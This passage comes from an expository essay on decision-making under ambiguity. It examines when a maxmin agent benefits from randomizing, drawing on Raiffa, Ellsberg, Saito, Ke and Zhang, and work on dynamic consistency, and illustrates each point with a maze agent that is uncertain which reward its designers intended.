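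$$\sum_{i} p_i\, x_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i} p_i\, y_i \quad \text{for every reachable point } y.$$

The policy is therefore a best choice under $p$. The converse is easier to prove, because a policy that does worse than another under every reward also does worse than it under every prior.

A maxmin agent never picks a policy that another one beats under every reward, since the better policy would also have a better worst case. The same is true of a minimax-regret agent. However averse to ambiguity either agent is, each of its choices is one that some expected-utility maximizer could have made. This result requires that every mixture is available and that the agent carries out the one it selects.

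In the three-action example, touching the zigzag (action C) gives a return of 0.4 under both rewards. Whatever probability the agent gives $r_1$, touching either the gem or the red line has an expected return of at least 0.5. An agent that touched the zigzag with all three objects in reach therefore could not be maximizing its expected return under any prior.

Without a coin, a maxmin agent would touch the zigzag, since the gem and the line are its only alternatives and either might be worth 0. With a coin, it would toss to choose between the gem and the line instead, as an agent with even odds on the two rewards might also do. An observer who saw only this choice could no longer tell that the agent was averse to ambiguity.

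Raiffa wanted people to give up their preference for known odds. Kuzmics allows that they may keep it, but shows that if they can randomize freely, expected utility under some prior can always account for their choices. An economist explaining behaviour might therefore do without ambiguity aversion. A designer choosing a rule for an agent has more difficulty drawing that conclusion, because the designer can know that some prior would justify the agent's choice without knowing which one to use.

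### Why a Bayesian has no use for the coin

A Bayesian, meaning someone who maximizes expected return under a single prior, could toss the coin in the three-action example only under the least favourable prior, which gives each reward a probability of one half. Under that prior, the gem, the red line and every mixture of the two have the same expected return, so walking straight to the gem is just as good. A Bayesian who gives $r_1$ a probability of 0.7 values the gem at 0.7 and the coin at 0.5, and so loses 0.2 by tossing.

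The general Bayesian objection to randomizing is that, under a single prior, a mixture is never worth more than the best action in it. Savage applied this to experimental design. Ellsberg quotes him as saying that "an ideal subjectivist would not need randomization at all", because such a person would choose the layout they expected to be most informative.

Savage knew that this conflicted with practice, since statisticians usually prefer random samples. He suggested that they are needed because of "the imperfection of actual people", and perhaps because an investigation usually concerns more than one person. A random sample guards against the experimenter's unconscious biases and makes the results useful to people who don't share the experimenter's opinions. Neither reason involves a dislike of unknown odds, and neither has much bearing on an agent alone in a maze, unless it has biases it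 cannot detect.

The objection assumes that the agent has a prior. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and his colleague Robert Schlaifer told decision-makers that they must adopt one that represents their best judgment, however vague that judgment is. Ellsberg thought this was asking a lot, and illustrated this with an urn of balls in ten colours in unknown proportions. Someone with no reason to favour any colour would have to give each a probability of one tenth, a number that comes from counting the possibilities, as with the CoinRun hypotheses. That person must then be willing to bet at nine to one against green, with no evidence that green is rare.

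In the maze, the disagreement is sharpest when the prior is almost even. If the agent's best guess for $r_1$ is 0.51, the gem is worth 0.51 and the coin 0.50. Under the Bayesian rule, the agent takes the gem, which raises its expected return by 0.01 but lowers its guaranteed return from 0.5 to 0. The agent should do this if 0.51 rests on good evidence. But if the agent made the number up because the theory requires one, it has given up the whole guarantee for a gain that may not exist.

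### A prior that follows the stakes

Kuzmics's result could be taken to mean that a maxmin agent is really a Bayesian whose belief is the least favourable prior. One way to test this is to change what the actions are worth without changing the evidence about the rewards. A belief should then stay the same, because probabilities in Savage's theory do not depend on prizes. Ellsberg lists the postulate that the size of a prize must not affect which event a person prefers to stake it on.

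Suppose that touching the red line pays 2 under $r_2$, where before it paid 1. Under a prior $q$ on $r_1$, the gem is still worth $q$, but the line is now worth $2(1-q)$. The agent's best return is lowest where the two are equal:

$$q = 2(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The least favourable prior on $r_1$ has moved from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has learned anything about whether the designers wanted yellow things or diagonal lines. If the line's reward under $r_2$ were 9, the prior on $r_1$ would be 0.9. This prior rises with the line's reward under $r_2$, so it does not represent a belief based on evidence.

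The behaviour differs too. A Bayesian who really believed the two rewards equally likely would respond to the doubled payoff by always touching the line, which is now worth 1 against the gem's 0.5. The maxmin agent touches the line less often than before. It touches the gem with probability 2/3 and the line with probability 1/3, because only this mix gives the same expected return, 2/3, under both rewards.

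Removing an object from the maze also moves the prior. If the red line is missing, the agent can choose between the gem and the zigzag. The gem is worthless under $r_2$, so mixing it in only lowers the worst case, and the agent touches the zigzag. The results for four mazes are:

| Objects within reach | What the maxmin agent does | Probabilities of $r_1$ that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Gem, zigzag | Touches the zigzag | 0.4 or less |
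| Red line, zigzag | Touches the zigzag | 0.6 or more |
| All three | Tosses a fair coin between gem and line | exactly 1/2 |
| All three, with the line worth 2 under $r_2$ | Gem with probability 2/3, line with 1/3 | exactly 2/3 |

Each row alone fits some prior, as Wald's theorem requires, but no prior fits the first two rows together. The agent prefers a safe 0.4 to a bet on $r_1$ and also to a bet on $r_2$. Ellsberg's subjects likewise prefer to draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. The coin hides ambiguity aversion only when the agent can bet on both sides.

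A defender of the "as if" reading can answer that the first two rows should count as one decision. Suppose the agent knows it will face one of those two mazes, with even odds, and must decide in advance what to do in each. Touching the zigzag in both guarantees 0.4. Touching the gem in one maze and the line in the other gives an expected 0.5 under either reward. A maxmin agent that plans for both mazes at once therefore picks the gem and the line, and an even prior explains its plan. Raiffa's tickets work the same way, with a coin deciding which of two choices will count. This answer works if the agent evaluates the whole plan by a single worst case. If it judges each maze only when it gets there, it will touch the zigzag every time.

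### Ellsberg's replies

Ellsberg's 1961 article, published in the same symposium as Raiffa's comment, already contained one reply. In a footnote, Ellsberg pointed out that he never let people choose both the colour and the urn freely, or told them beforehand which gambles they would be offered. He wrote that if these conditions were changed, as in some of Raiffa's experiments, people could toss a coin to pick the colour, and this might affect their answers. Someone who can only accept or refuse a bet that pays $100 on red from the unknown urn cannot use a coin this way, because they do not choose the colour.

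In the thesis he went through the free-choice argument and accepted it. He even worked out what his own decision rule implies for it. The rule takes an average of the expected utility under the person's best guess and the lowest expected utility over the distributions that she considers reasonable. In his example, winning $100 has a utility of 10, winning nothing has 0, and the person is indifferent between an even chance of $100 and a certain $40, so $40 has a utility of 5. Her best guess is that half of the balls are red, but she finds anything from a quarter to three quarters reasonable, and she weights the best guess and the worst case equally. A bet on red from the unknown urn is then worth

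$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2.5 = 3.75$$

A bet on black is worth the same. The coin bet is worth 5 under every distribution, so she should be willing to pay $40 for it and less than $40 for either colour alone. The rule therefore allows for Raiffa's students raising their bids, so their change of mind was no evidence against it. Raiffa had not tried offering them only the bet on red next, but Ellsberg guessed that if he had, they might well have gone back to bidding $5.

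Ellsberg added that someone other than the bettor can toss the coin. He would pay full price for a bet on red if he knew that the person offering it had tossed a coin to choose the colour, that the balls in the urn were drawn at random from a large population that was half red, or that someone had picked the number of red balls at random from 0 to 100. In each case his chance of winning is one half. A bet on red that reached him by a process he knew nothing about would not guarantee him that chance, and he would pay less for it.

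He disagreed with the three-colour argument. He was indifferent between the two tickets, and he still preferred red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". He rejected the step, which Raiffa had called strict dominance, from preferring each of Ticket 1's bets to preferring Ticket 1. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), which Raiffa wrote with Duncan Luce, one act dominates another if it has a better result in every state of nature. The states here are the six combinations of a toss and a colour. Ticket 1 does better if the ball is red and the coin lands heads, and Ticket 2 does better if the ball is red and the coin lands tails, so neither dominates.

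The step depends on a stronger principle that Luce and Raiffa listed as Rubin's axiom, after the statistician Herman Rubin. It says that if a known chance decides whether a person's choice will matter, the person should choose as if it certainly will. This is close to the sure-thing principle, which people with Ellsberg's preferences have already rejected. Raiffa's tickets therefore show that the usual preferences conflict with the axiom, but they can't persuade someone who is prepared to give it up. Luce and Raiffa had called the axiom the weakest link in their argument that a mixture should never be better than every option in it.

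Ellsberg admitted that he too had once thought the principle almost impossible to challenge, and was surprised when he wanted to violate it. His position conflicts with the independence axiom, which economists use to measure utility, because he values a lottery between two bets at more than either bet. He has to assume that people obey the standard axioms for coins and other familiar random devices, and violate them only when the odds are vague.

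The value he gives the coin also depends on how pessimistic the agent is. He thought a sensible person might give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. In the three-action example, an agent that gives the best case weight $\alpha$ and the worst case $1-\alpha$ would value the gem at $\alpha$ and the coin at 0.5, so it would want the coin only if $\alpha$ were below one half. Ellsberg suspected that his own $\alpha$ was unusually high.

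Savage had been puzzled by statisticians' taste for random samples, and Ellsberg conjectured that ambiguity might also explain some of it. If a statistician chooses her sample at random, the probabilities of errors of various sizes may be the same under every distribution she considers reasonable. She can then state her method's average error over many studies and bet on it at long odds, which she might not be willing to do with a sample she picked herself. Ellsberg agreed that a Bayesian could explain many cases of random sampling without ambiguity.

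His last example puts the two bets on the unknown urn, one on red and one on black, into separate, identical-looking envelopes. A statistician might pay $30 for an envelope that someone hands him, but $40 if a fair coin decides which one he gets. If he then opens it and finds the bet on red, he need not be willing to pay even ten cents to exchange it for a bet on the known urn. Ellsberg thought the statistician might also pay $40 if the coin had picked the envelope before anyone made him the offer.

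## The reply that a coin helps only if it is resolved after the uncertainty

Ellsberg agreed with Raiffa that a bettor who may choose the colour can get an even chance from the unknown urn by tossing a coin. Some later critics dispute even this. Raiffa calculates the bettor's chance of winning with the coin for each colour the ball might be. She could equally consider the bet she would hold after each result of the toss, and then the coin doesn't seem to help.

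### Two trees for one bet

*Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) draws these two calculations as trees. In Raiffa's tree, the ball is drawn first, giving a red branch and a black branch, and on both the coin bet looks exactly like a bet on the known urn.

In the coin-first tree, the bettor holds a bet on red from the unknown urn after heads and a bet on black from the same urn after tails. Either way she has a bet with unknown odds, which is what she wanted to avoid.

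The two trees end in the same four results with the same prizes. Someone with a single probability $p$ for red gets one half from both. But take a maxmin bettor who thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls are red, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. The ball-first tree gives her

$$\min_{p}\left[\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 (1-p)\right] = 0.5$$

and the coin-first tree gives her

$$\tfrac12 \min_{p}\, p \;+\; \tfrac12 \min_{p}\,(1-p) \;=\; \tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(0.4) \;=\; 0.4$$

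In the coin-first tree, she finds the worst case after heads and the worst case after tails, then averages the two. An average of two minima is never higher than the minimum of the average, so this method never gives a mixture a higher value than taking the worst case once over the whole mixture. Here the coin bet is worth the same as a bet on either colour, so she has no reason to toss the coin.

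Saito objects that Raiffa took the ball-first tree for granted. He considers both trees legitimate, and thinks the coin-first tree makes more sense for someone who believes the ball's colour is realized after the toss. In Raiffa's own version, somebody has already drawn the ball and is hiding it, an order that suits his argument. Saito adds Ellsberg's objection that the bettor often cannot choose the colour. He also objects that she may not abide by the coin once it has landed, which the next section discusses.

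The coin-first value is odd, though, if nobody touches the urn after the toss. After heads the bettor supposes that 40 of the balls are red, and after tails that 60 are, but the coin cannot change what is in the urn. Whatever the urn contains, the coin bet wins half the time, even if somebody draws the ball an hour after the toss. So the order of events matters less than Saito's remark suggests. The coin loses its value if the odds after heads could differ from the odds after tails.

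A defender of the coin-first tree can reply that the bettor will know how the coin landed before she learns the colour. She will then hold a bet that she values at 0.4, whichever bet it is, so it seems strange for her to value the plan at 0.5 beforehand. This is a real difficulty, but it concerns what she will think later and doesn't show that her chance of winning is below one half.

### Reversal of order

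The assumption that the two trees are worth the same goes back to 1963, when Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a theory of subjective probability that used two kinds of gamble, a horse race with no agreed odds and a roulette wheel with known odds. For a prize that depends on both, they assumed that it doesn't matter whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Economists call this axiom reversal of order. It holds for anyone who maximizes expected utility under a single probability distribution, since the two trees then have the same value.

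Later versions of the framework, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's, build in the assumption by describing a bet only by the lottery it gives for each outcome of the race. The description is the same whether the wheel spins before or after the race, so the theory cannot represent a preference between the two. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion therefore expresses a preference for coins tossed after the race.

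Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, show what this leaves out. They start with four bets, which pay $10 on heads, on tails, on red and on black. Someone averse to ambiguity prefers either coin bet to either colour bet. Then they consider a diagonal bet, which pays $10 on heads with red and on tails with black, and nothing otherwise. This is Raiffa's coin bet, and one can arrive at it from two directions:

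- Start with the two colour bets and let the coin choose between them. The coin has known odds, so this seems to reduce the bettor's exposure to ambiguity, and she should like the result better than either colour bet.
- Start with the two coin bets and let the ball choose between them, heads if it is red and tails if it is black. The urn has unknown odds, so this seems to add ambiguity, and she should like the result less than either coin bet.

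Somebody who dislikes unknown odds could plausibly have either reaction. The Anscombe–Aumann framework allows only the favorable one, because it describes the diagonal bet and a plain bet on heads identically and so requires the bettor to be indifferent between them.

The restriction also covers bets with different descriptions. Monet and Vergopoulos change the diagonal bet so that a red ball gives $10 on heads and nothing on tails, while a black ball gives $1 on heads and $9 on tails. A risk-neutral bettor expects $5 from the coin whichever colour is drawn, so the framework requires her to value this bet at $5, like a plain bet on heads. Suppose instead that she takes the coin first, and that at least 40% of the balls are of each colour. After heads she has $10 on red and $1 on black, which is worth $4.60 in the worst case. After tails she has nothing on red and $9 on black, which is worth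 $3.60. The average is $4.10, compared with $4 for the original diagonal bet when she takes the coin first.

They think the right order depends on the application, and that general arguments for either order are hard to find. Where a problem doesn't specify the order, they call the choice subjective. They still favour the coin-first order for a theory of ambiguity aversion, because they think the usual order unjustifiably limits how averse a person can be. With the coin first, for example, an investor will neither buy nor sell an uncertain asset over a wider range of prices.

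The order matters only when the options cover each other's bad cases, and those are the options for which the maxmin rule recommends a coin. Lu (2021), in *Random ambiguity*, drops the general axiom but keeps a weaker one, certainty reversal of order, under which the order makes no difference when one of the two options is a sure thing. Suppose a coin decides between a bet on red from the unknown urn and a certain 0.5. The worst case is $\tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.45$ whether the ball is drawn or the coin is tossed first. In Lu's model, the agent places no value on a coin that lands before the ambiguous matter is settled. Lu adds that the same would probably hold for a choice that somebody randomizes in her head.

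### Making the coin part of the unknown

One can avoid the question of order by treating the coin as one more thing the bettor doesn't know. There are then four possibilities: heads with red, heads with black, tails with red and tails with black. She has a set of probability distributions over these four, and judges each bet by the distribution in the set that is worst for it.

The coin's value now depends on which distributions she includes. If each of them gives red the same chance after heads as after tails, the coin bet wins half the time under every distribution and is worth 0.5. If she also includes a distribution in which red has a 40% chance after heads and a 60% chance after tails, the coin bet is worth only 0.4, as in the coin-first tree. So the argument about timing becomes an argument about whether the color drawn is independent of the coin, which is easier to check. With an ordinary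 coin and an urn filled last week, she has no reason to include a distribution in which the two are dependent.

The economists Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey studied this set-up in 1996 for agents who follow Choquet expected utility instead of the maxmin rule. Such an agent gives each event a weight, and the weights for red and black can add up to less than 1. They found that this agent can be averse to ambiguity without wanting to randomize. In 2001 Peter Klibanoff asked what happens if the coin must be independent of the ambiguous matter. A maxmin agent can meet this requirement and still dislike ambiguity and value the coin. A Choquet agent who is averse to ambiguity in the usual sense can meet it only by becoming an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

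Without reversal of order, a dislike of unknown odds does not by itself imply a preference for randomizing. An agent with a reward set follows the maxmin rule, so whether a coin helps it depends on whether the coin is independent of the reward.

### Saito's measure of faith in the coin

Saito doesn't choose between the trees. He lets an agent give some weight to each, and shows how to find the weight from the agent's choices. The agent first picks a menu $A$ of bets and later picks one bet from the menu, perhaps at random. Let $\rho(f)$ be the probability of picking bet $f$, and let $u(f)$ be its maxmin value. The menu is then worth

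$$U(A) = \max_{\rho}\left[\, \delta\, u\!\left(\sum_{f} \rho(f) f\right) + (1-\delta) \sum_{f} \rho(f)\, u(f) \right]$$

The first term merges the bets colour by colour and then takes the worst case, which is the ball-first calculation. The second takes the worst case of each bet and then averages the results, which is the coin-first calculation. The weight $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and Saito interprets it as the agent's belief that randomizing removes the effects of uncertainty. Raiffa assumed that $\delta$ is 1.

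Since people can randomize in their heads, an observer may never see a coin. Saito therefore infers $\delta$ from what an agent will give up for a larger menu. Suppose a bettor values a bet on red at 0.4, a bet on black at 0.4 and a bet on the known urn at 0.5. The menu of both colour bets is worth 0.4 to her if $\delta = 0$, because the right to choose her colour adds nothing, and 0.5 if $\delta = 1$. If she values the menu at 0.46, $\delta$ is 0.6, because 0.46 is 60% of the way from 0.4 to 0.5. Saito proves that among agents with the same set of probabilities, a higher $\delta$ always goes with a stronger taste for both large menus and randomizing.

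One can also express $\delta$ as a price. Let $|C|$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest probability of red that the bettor considers possible, and suppose she is indifferent between the colours. If she may choose the colour, the chance of winning that she would give up to bet on the known urn instead is

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,|C|}{2}$$

If the share of red is between 40% and 60%, $|C|$ is 0.2. At $\delta = 0.6$ she would give up 0.04 of her chance of winning, so she would be indifferent between the unknown urn and a known one that paid off 46% of the time. If the experimenter chooses the colour, she has nothing to randomize over and would give up $|C|/2 = 0.1$ whatever her $\delta$. The same person can thus look quite averse to ambiguity with Ellsberg's fixed bets and much less so when she may choose her colour, as Raiffa's students could.

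It also means that a bettor's behaviour is a poor guide to how much she thinks she knows. A bettor with a $|C|$ of 0.6 and a $\delta$ of 0.9 would pay 0.03 to bet on the known urn instead of the unknown one when she may pick the colour. Another with a $|C|$ of 0.2 and no faith in the coin would pay 0.1, although she has a much better idea of what the unknown urn contains.

The formula puts a condition on the coin in the three-action example. Suppose the agent allows every probability for $r_1$ from 0 to 1. The fair coin between the gem and the line is worth 0.5 if one takes the reward first, and 0 if one takes the coin first, because either object alone might be worthless. Its overall value is therefore $0.5\,\delta$. The zigzag is worth 0.4 on both calculations. The coin wins only if

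$$0.5\,\delta > 0.4, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta > 0.8$$

Combining the zigzag with the coin doesn't help. If the agent touches the zigzag with probability $c$ and splits the rest evenly, the mixture is worth $0.5\,\delta + c\,(0.4 - 0.5\,\delta)$. This increases with $c$ when $\delta$ is below 0.8 and decreases when $\delta$ is above 0.8, so the best value of $c$ is either 1 or 0.

An agent that is 75% confident in its coin should therefore leave it alone, which is a stricter standard than the coin's lead of 0.1 over the zigzag might suggest. The standard relaxes if the agent knows something about the reward, because the coin then has less to lose. The coin wins whenever $(1-\delta)|C|$ is below 0.2:

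| Probabilities the agent allows for $r_1$ | Spread | The coin beats the zigzag if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | $\delta$ is above 0.8 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | $\delta$ is above 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | $\delta$ is above 0 |

Saito regards both ends of the scale as rather extreme and conjectures that most people fall between them. Experimenters have since tested this. Saito's $\delta$ describes an attitude. A designer would prefer to know which value is correct, but he says that depends on the person.

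### When only part of the matter is settled

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, tie the value of the coin to how the unknown odds come about. The agent in their model imagines that nature moves twice. Before the agent acts, nature has already chosen a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions, from a collection $\mathcal{M}$ of such sets. After the agent acts, nature chooses one distribution from that scenario. The agent knows the collection but not the scenario. One can write this order of moves as

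$$V(\rho) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \sum_{f} \rho(f) \, \min_{p \in M} \, \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

The average over the coin is taken between two minima. The coin can hedge against the outer minimum, because the scenario chosen there doesn't depend on how the coin lands, but not against the inner one, where the choice can depend on it.

An urn that somebody fills in two stages makes this concrete. Before the toss, an assistant puts in 90 balls in unknown colours. The bettor tosses her coin and names a colour, and the assistant then adds 10 more balls, again in colours of his own choosing. If $k$ of the first 90 are red, the final number of red balls is anywhere from $k$ to $k + 10$. After heads she is betting on red, and the worst case is $k$ red balls. After tails she is betting on black, and the worst case is $k+10$ red balls. The coin bet is therefore worth

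$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{k}{100} \;+\; \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{100-(k+10)}{100} \;=\; 0.45$$

The $k$ cancels, so her ignorance about the first 90 balls doesn't lower the value of her bet, but the last 10 balls lower it by 0.05. If the assistant adds a fraction $w$ of the balls after the toss, the coin bet is worth $(1-w)/2$. This equals the value of a bet on the known urn if he adds none, and it is 0 if he fills the whole urn after she has named her colour.

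In the three-action example, the coin would then beat the zigzag as long as $w$ is below 0.2. This is Saito's threshold, with $1-w$ in place of $\delta$. Ke and Zhang's version has the advantage that $w$ describes a property of the urn and could be learned by watching the assistant.

### Reward sets shaped like boxes

Researchers who study robust decision processes treat the same question as one about the shape of the reward set. They call the box-shaped sets mentioned earlier, in which each action's reward in each state varies independently, "rectangular across state-action pairs". An agent facing such a set needs no coin, and Grand-Clément shows that the same is true when the transition probabilities also have separate ranges.

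For rewards alone the proof takes one line. State-action frequencies are never negative, so the return is lowest when every reward is at the bottom of its range:

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_{\min}(s,a)$$

The worst reward function, $r_{\min}$, is the same for every policy. An agent that maximizes its worst case is therefore maximizing one known reward and doesn't need to randomize.

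The reward set in the three-action example is not a box, because the values of the gem and the line are linked. In the smallest box containing that set, each can be worth 0 or 1 regardless of the other. The box therefore includes a reward function under which both are worthless, so the coin guarantees nothing and the zigzag is best, with a guarantee of 0.4. The coin-first tree gives the same numbers, because someone who takes the coin first looks for a separate worst case after each way it might land, and a box allows all of those worst cases to hold at once.

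Grand-Clément turns the problem into a game in which two players alternate. In even periods the agent picks an action, which becomes part of the state. In odd periods an adversary picks a value from the range for that state and action. (He writes the game for uncertain transitions, but the adversary could pick rewards in the same way.) The adversary moves after the coin has landed and can see the result.

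An intermediate kind of set is rectangular only across states, so the rewards of different actions in one state may be linked, but rewards in different states vary independently. In the matching game, a coin can still help because both players move at the same moment, so the adversary knows the agent's probabilities but not the action the agent will draw. However, the agent can no longer hedge between states. In the earlier insurance example, the risky action in the second state gave its highest reward when the first state's reward was lowest. If the unknown number $t$ can differ between the two states, the risky action no longer provides this insurance, and the best guarantee falls from 0.25 to 0.

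| When the adversary picks the reward | Best guarantee, three-action example | Best guarantee, insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the agent starts | 0.5, with a coin | 0.25, with a coin |
| Separately in each state, without seeing the action | 0.5, with a coin | 0, without a coin |
| After seeing each action | 0.4, without a coin | 0, without a coin |

Rectangular sets are popular because they make problems with uncertain transitions much easier to solve. When only the rewards are uncertain, the earlier linear program handles linked rewards without assuming rectangularity. A designer who puts a separate error bar on each reward gets a deterministic policy, and may not notice that the error bars caused it. Separate error bars amount to assuming that an adversary sees each action before setting its reward. In the maze, this discards the information that either the gem or the line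 is the right thing to touch, which is worth 0.1 to the agent.

A designer who cannot decide between the two assumptions could weight them as Saito does. With $t$ as the worst return over the linked rewards, the objective becomes

$$\delta\, t \;+\; (1-\delta) \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_{\min}(s,a)$$

This is still linear in $t$ and $\mu$, so the program is no harder to solve than before.

### An intention or a verdict

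These authors write about urns, bets and abstract decision processes, so applying their distinction to an agent that doesn't know what people want from it is an inference, though the parallel is close.

Suppose the maze's designers decided before the run whether they wanted yellow things or diagonal lines, and wrote their decision in a note that the agent cannot read. Whichever the note specifies, the coin gives an even chance of touching the right object. The decision has already been made, even though the agent doesn't know it, so the ball-first tree applies and the coin is worth 0.5.

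Now suppose that the designers never thought about colour and shape. After the run, a reviewer watches a recording and decides whether the agent did what they wanted. If it walked to the gem, he may feel that the point was obviously the line, and if it walked to the line, he may feel that the point was obviously the colour. An agent that cannot rule this out has a box as its reward set, because the line is no longer guaranteed to be right if the gem is wrong. The coin then guarantees nothing. The zigzag does better only if the agent can be sure how the reviewer will react to it, and someone who decides afterwards could reject a compromise too. In that case every action has a worst case of 0, and the maxmin rule does not favour any of them.

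As with the urn, timing can be a misleading guide to whether the hedge works. A reviewer who gives his verdict a week later but takes it from the note leaves the hedge intact. So does one who asks a colleague to choose between colour and shape without telling her what the agent did. In both cases the verdict comes after the toss but doesn't depend on it. An early decision can fail to protect the agent if whoever made it could predict the output of the agent's random number generator and chose the goal based on that prediction.

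Many cases will fall in between. The designers may have had yellow in mind, for example, but loosely enough that a reviewer could switch to the other reading after watching the recording. Let $w$ be the highest probability of that switch, whichever goal the designers started with. By Ke and Zhang's reasoning, the coin is worth $(1-w)/2$. At $w = 0.1$ this is 0.45, which beats the zigzag, and at $w = 0.3$ it is 0.35, which doesn't. The designers can lower $w$ by writing down the goal before the run, even in a form the agent can't use, and telling reviewers to judge by it.

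## Whether the agent will abide by the coin once it has landed

If the designers settled their goal before the run, the agent's coin is independent of the reward, and a fair toss between the gem and the red line has an expected value of 0.5 under either candidate reward. But the agent gets that value only if it touches whichever object the coin picks, and an agent that follows the maxmin rule might not do so.

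Suppose the coin picks the gem (action A). The toss carries no information about the reward, so the agent still cannot tell whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is true. If it applies the maxmin rule again, it touches the zigzag (action C), whose worst case is 0.4, rather than the gem, whose worst case is 0. It would do the same if the coin had picked the line. An agent that foresees this knows it will get 0.4 however the coin lands, so it gains nothing by tossing the coin instead of touching the zigzag at once. Only an agent that commits to the result gets an expected reward of 0.5.

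The agent may also be tempted to toss again once the coin has landed on the gem, because a new toss is worth 0.5 and so looks better than either the gem or the zigzag. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that an ambiguity-averse bettor who cannot commit will want to flip "ad infinitum", and may end up on the safe bet. The outcome can be worse in the maze. If each toss takes one time step and $\gamma = 0.9$, a new toss is worth 0.45, which still beats the zigzag. An agent that always expects to abide by the next toss therefore keeps tossing, never touches anything and earns 0. If the number of tosses is limited, an agent that reasons backwards sees that it would go to the zigzag after the last one. The agent then never tosses, because the last toss is worth less than touching the zigzag straight away, and so is every toss before it.

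A Bayesian with an even prior does not have this problem, because it values the gem at 0.5 and the zigzag at 0.4 both before and after the toss. The maxmin agent lacks dynamic consistency, which means still wanting, when the time comes, to carry out the plan one judged best beforehand.

### Why consistency alone does not rescue the coin

Dynamic consistency can prevent an agent from collecting the 0.5. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016) proved in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* that dynamically consistent people are indifferent to ex ante randomization, where the coin is resolved before the ambiguous matter. Someone who likes two bets equally therefore gains nothing by letting such a coin choose between them. A consistent and ambiguity-averse person can still strictly prefer some ex post randomizations, where the coin is resolved afterwards.

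A bettor facing Ellsberg's urn, whose mix of red and black balls is unknown, likes a bet on red and a bet on black equally. She plans to bet on red after heads and black after tails. The coin flip gives her no information about the urn, so after tails she still likes the two bets equally. If she is consistent, switching from black to red after tails doesn't change the value of her plan. But with that switch she bets on red however the coin lands, so her original plan was worth exactly as much as a bet on red.

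Bade (2022) proves a closely related theorem by contradiction in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, and the three-action example fits her proof. Suppose that tossing the coin is the best plan. A consistent agent must then be willing to touch the gem when the coin picks it, even with the zigzag in reach. If the agent also regards the coin as independent, meaning that no result of the toss changes its preferences, it must rank the gem and the zigzag as it did before the toss. But it preferred the zigzag then, so it would not be willing to touch the gem, which is a contradiction. Bade concludes that an ambiguity-averse agent with both properties must be a Bayesian. Keeping a strict aversion to ambiguity therefore requires dropping one of the properties, and the proposals below differ mainly in which one they drop.

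The argument fails for ex post randomization because the bettor never holds a bet on one colour while the colour is still unknown. Suppose she buys a ticket that pays on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it is black, and the seller shows her the ball before tossing the coin. If she thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls are red, the ticket is worth 0.5 to her and a bet on red is worth 0.4. She would prefer the bet on red after seeing a red ball, and the ticket after seeing a black one. Because she prefers the bet on red in only one of the two cases, consistency doesn't require her to prefer it beforehand.

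"Resolved" here must mean that the bettor has learned the result. In Raiffa's version the colour is settled before the toss, but she sees the coin before the ball and can still change her mind. Whether the coin hedges her bet depends on whether the colour is independent of it, but her temptation to abandon the coin depends on what she knows while she can still act. The maze agent is in the same position, since the note exists but the agent hasn't read it. An agent that could read the note would touch the right object without needing a coin.

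### Letting the past toss count

One way out is to deny that touching the gem after a toss is the same choice as touching it with no toss. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. When her son loses the toss, he reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, and demands another toss. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Machina thinks she is right, and that her son is wrong to ignore a risk that she and the children have already borne.

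Machina gives up consequentialism, the principle that a person should base each choice only on what can still happen. According to *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, this is the most common response to Peter Hammond's finding that the usual method of planning a sequence of choices commits a person to expected utility. Others, including Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, gave up dynamic consistency instead and recommended that people anticipate their later choices, as the agent does when it goes straight to the zigzag.

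For the maxmin agent, Machina's advice means judging the whole plan, including the branch on which the coin picked the line. If the agent holds that branch fixed and considers switching from the gem to the zigzag, the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Return under $r_1$ | Return under $r_2$ | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem on heads, line on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zigzag on heads, line on tails | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

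Switching only after heads would lower the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.2, so the agent abides by the coin. Ellsberg's statistician similarly opened the envelope that a coin had chosen, found the bet on red, and kept it, though he could have exchanged it for free.

The obvious objection to abiding by the coin is that once it has landed heads, the agent is standing in front of a gem that may be worthless, and what it would have done on tails cannot change that. I don't think any calculation settles this, because one side is comparing policies, where abiding by the coin is better, and the other is comparing acts, where touching the zigzag is safer. The objection has less force against a designer, who chooses the policy before the coin lands and has no reason to prefer one that will later abandon its plan.

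The advice also depends on where the plan begins. Suppose a random draw decided which square of the maze the agent started on. The agent could treat that draw as its coin, touching the gem from some squares and the line from others, and need no toss. Or it could begin the plan once it knows its square, and toss. Under Machina's rule, past risks count, but the rule leaves open how far back the agent should look. The agent must also remember what it tossed and what it planned to do on the other result. People may find this hard or unappealing. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

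### Leaving preferences as they were before the toss

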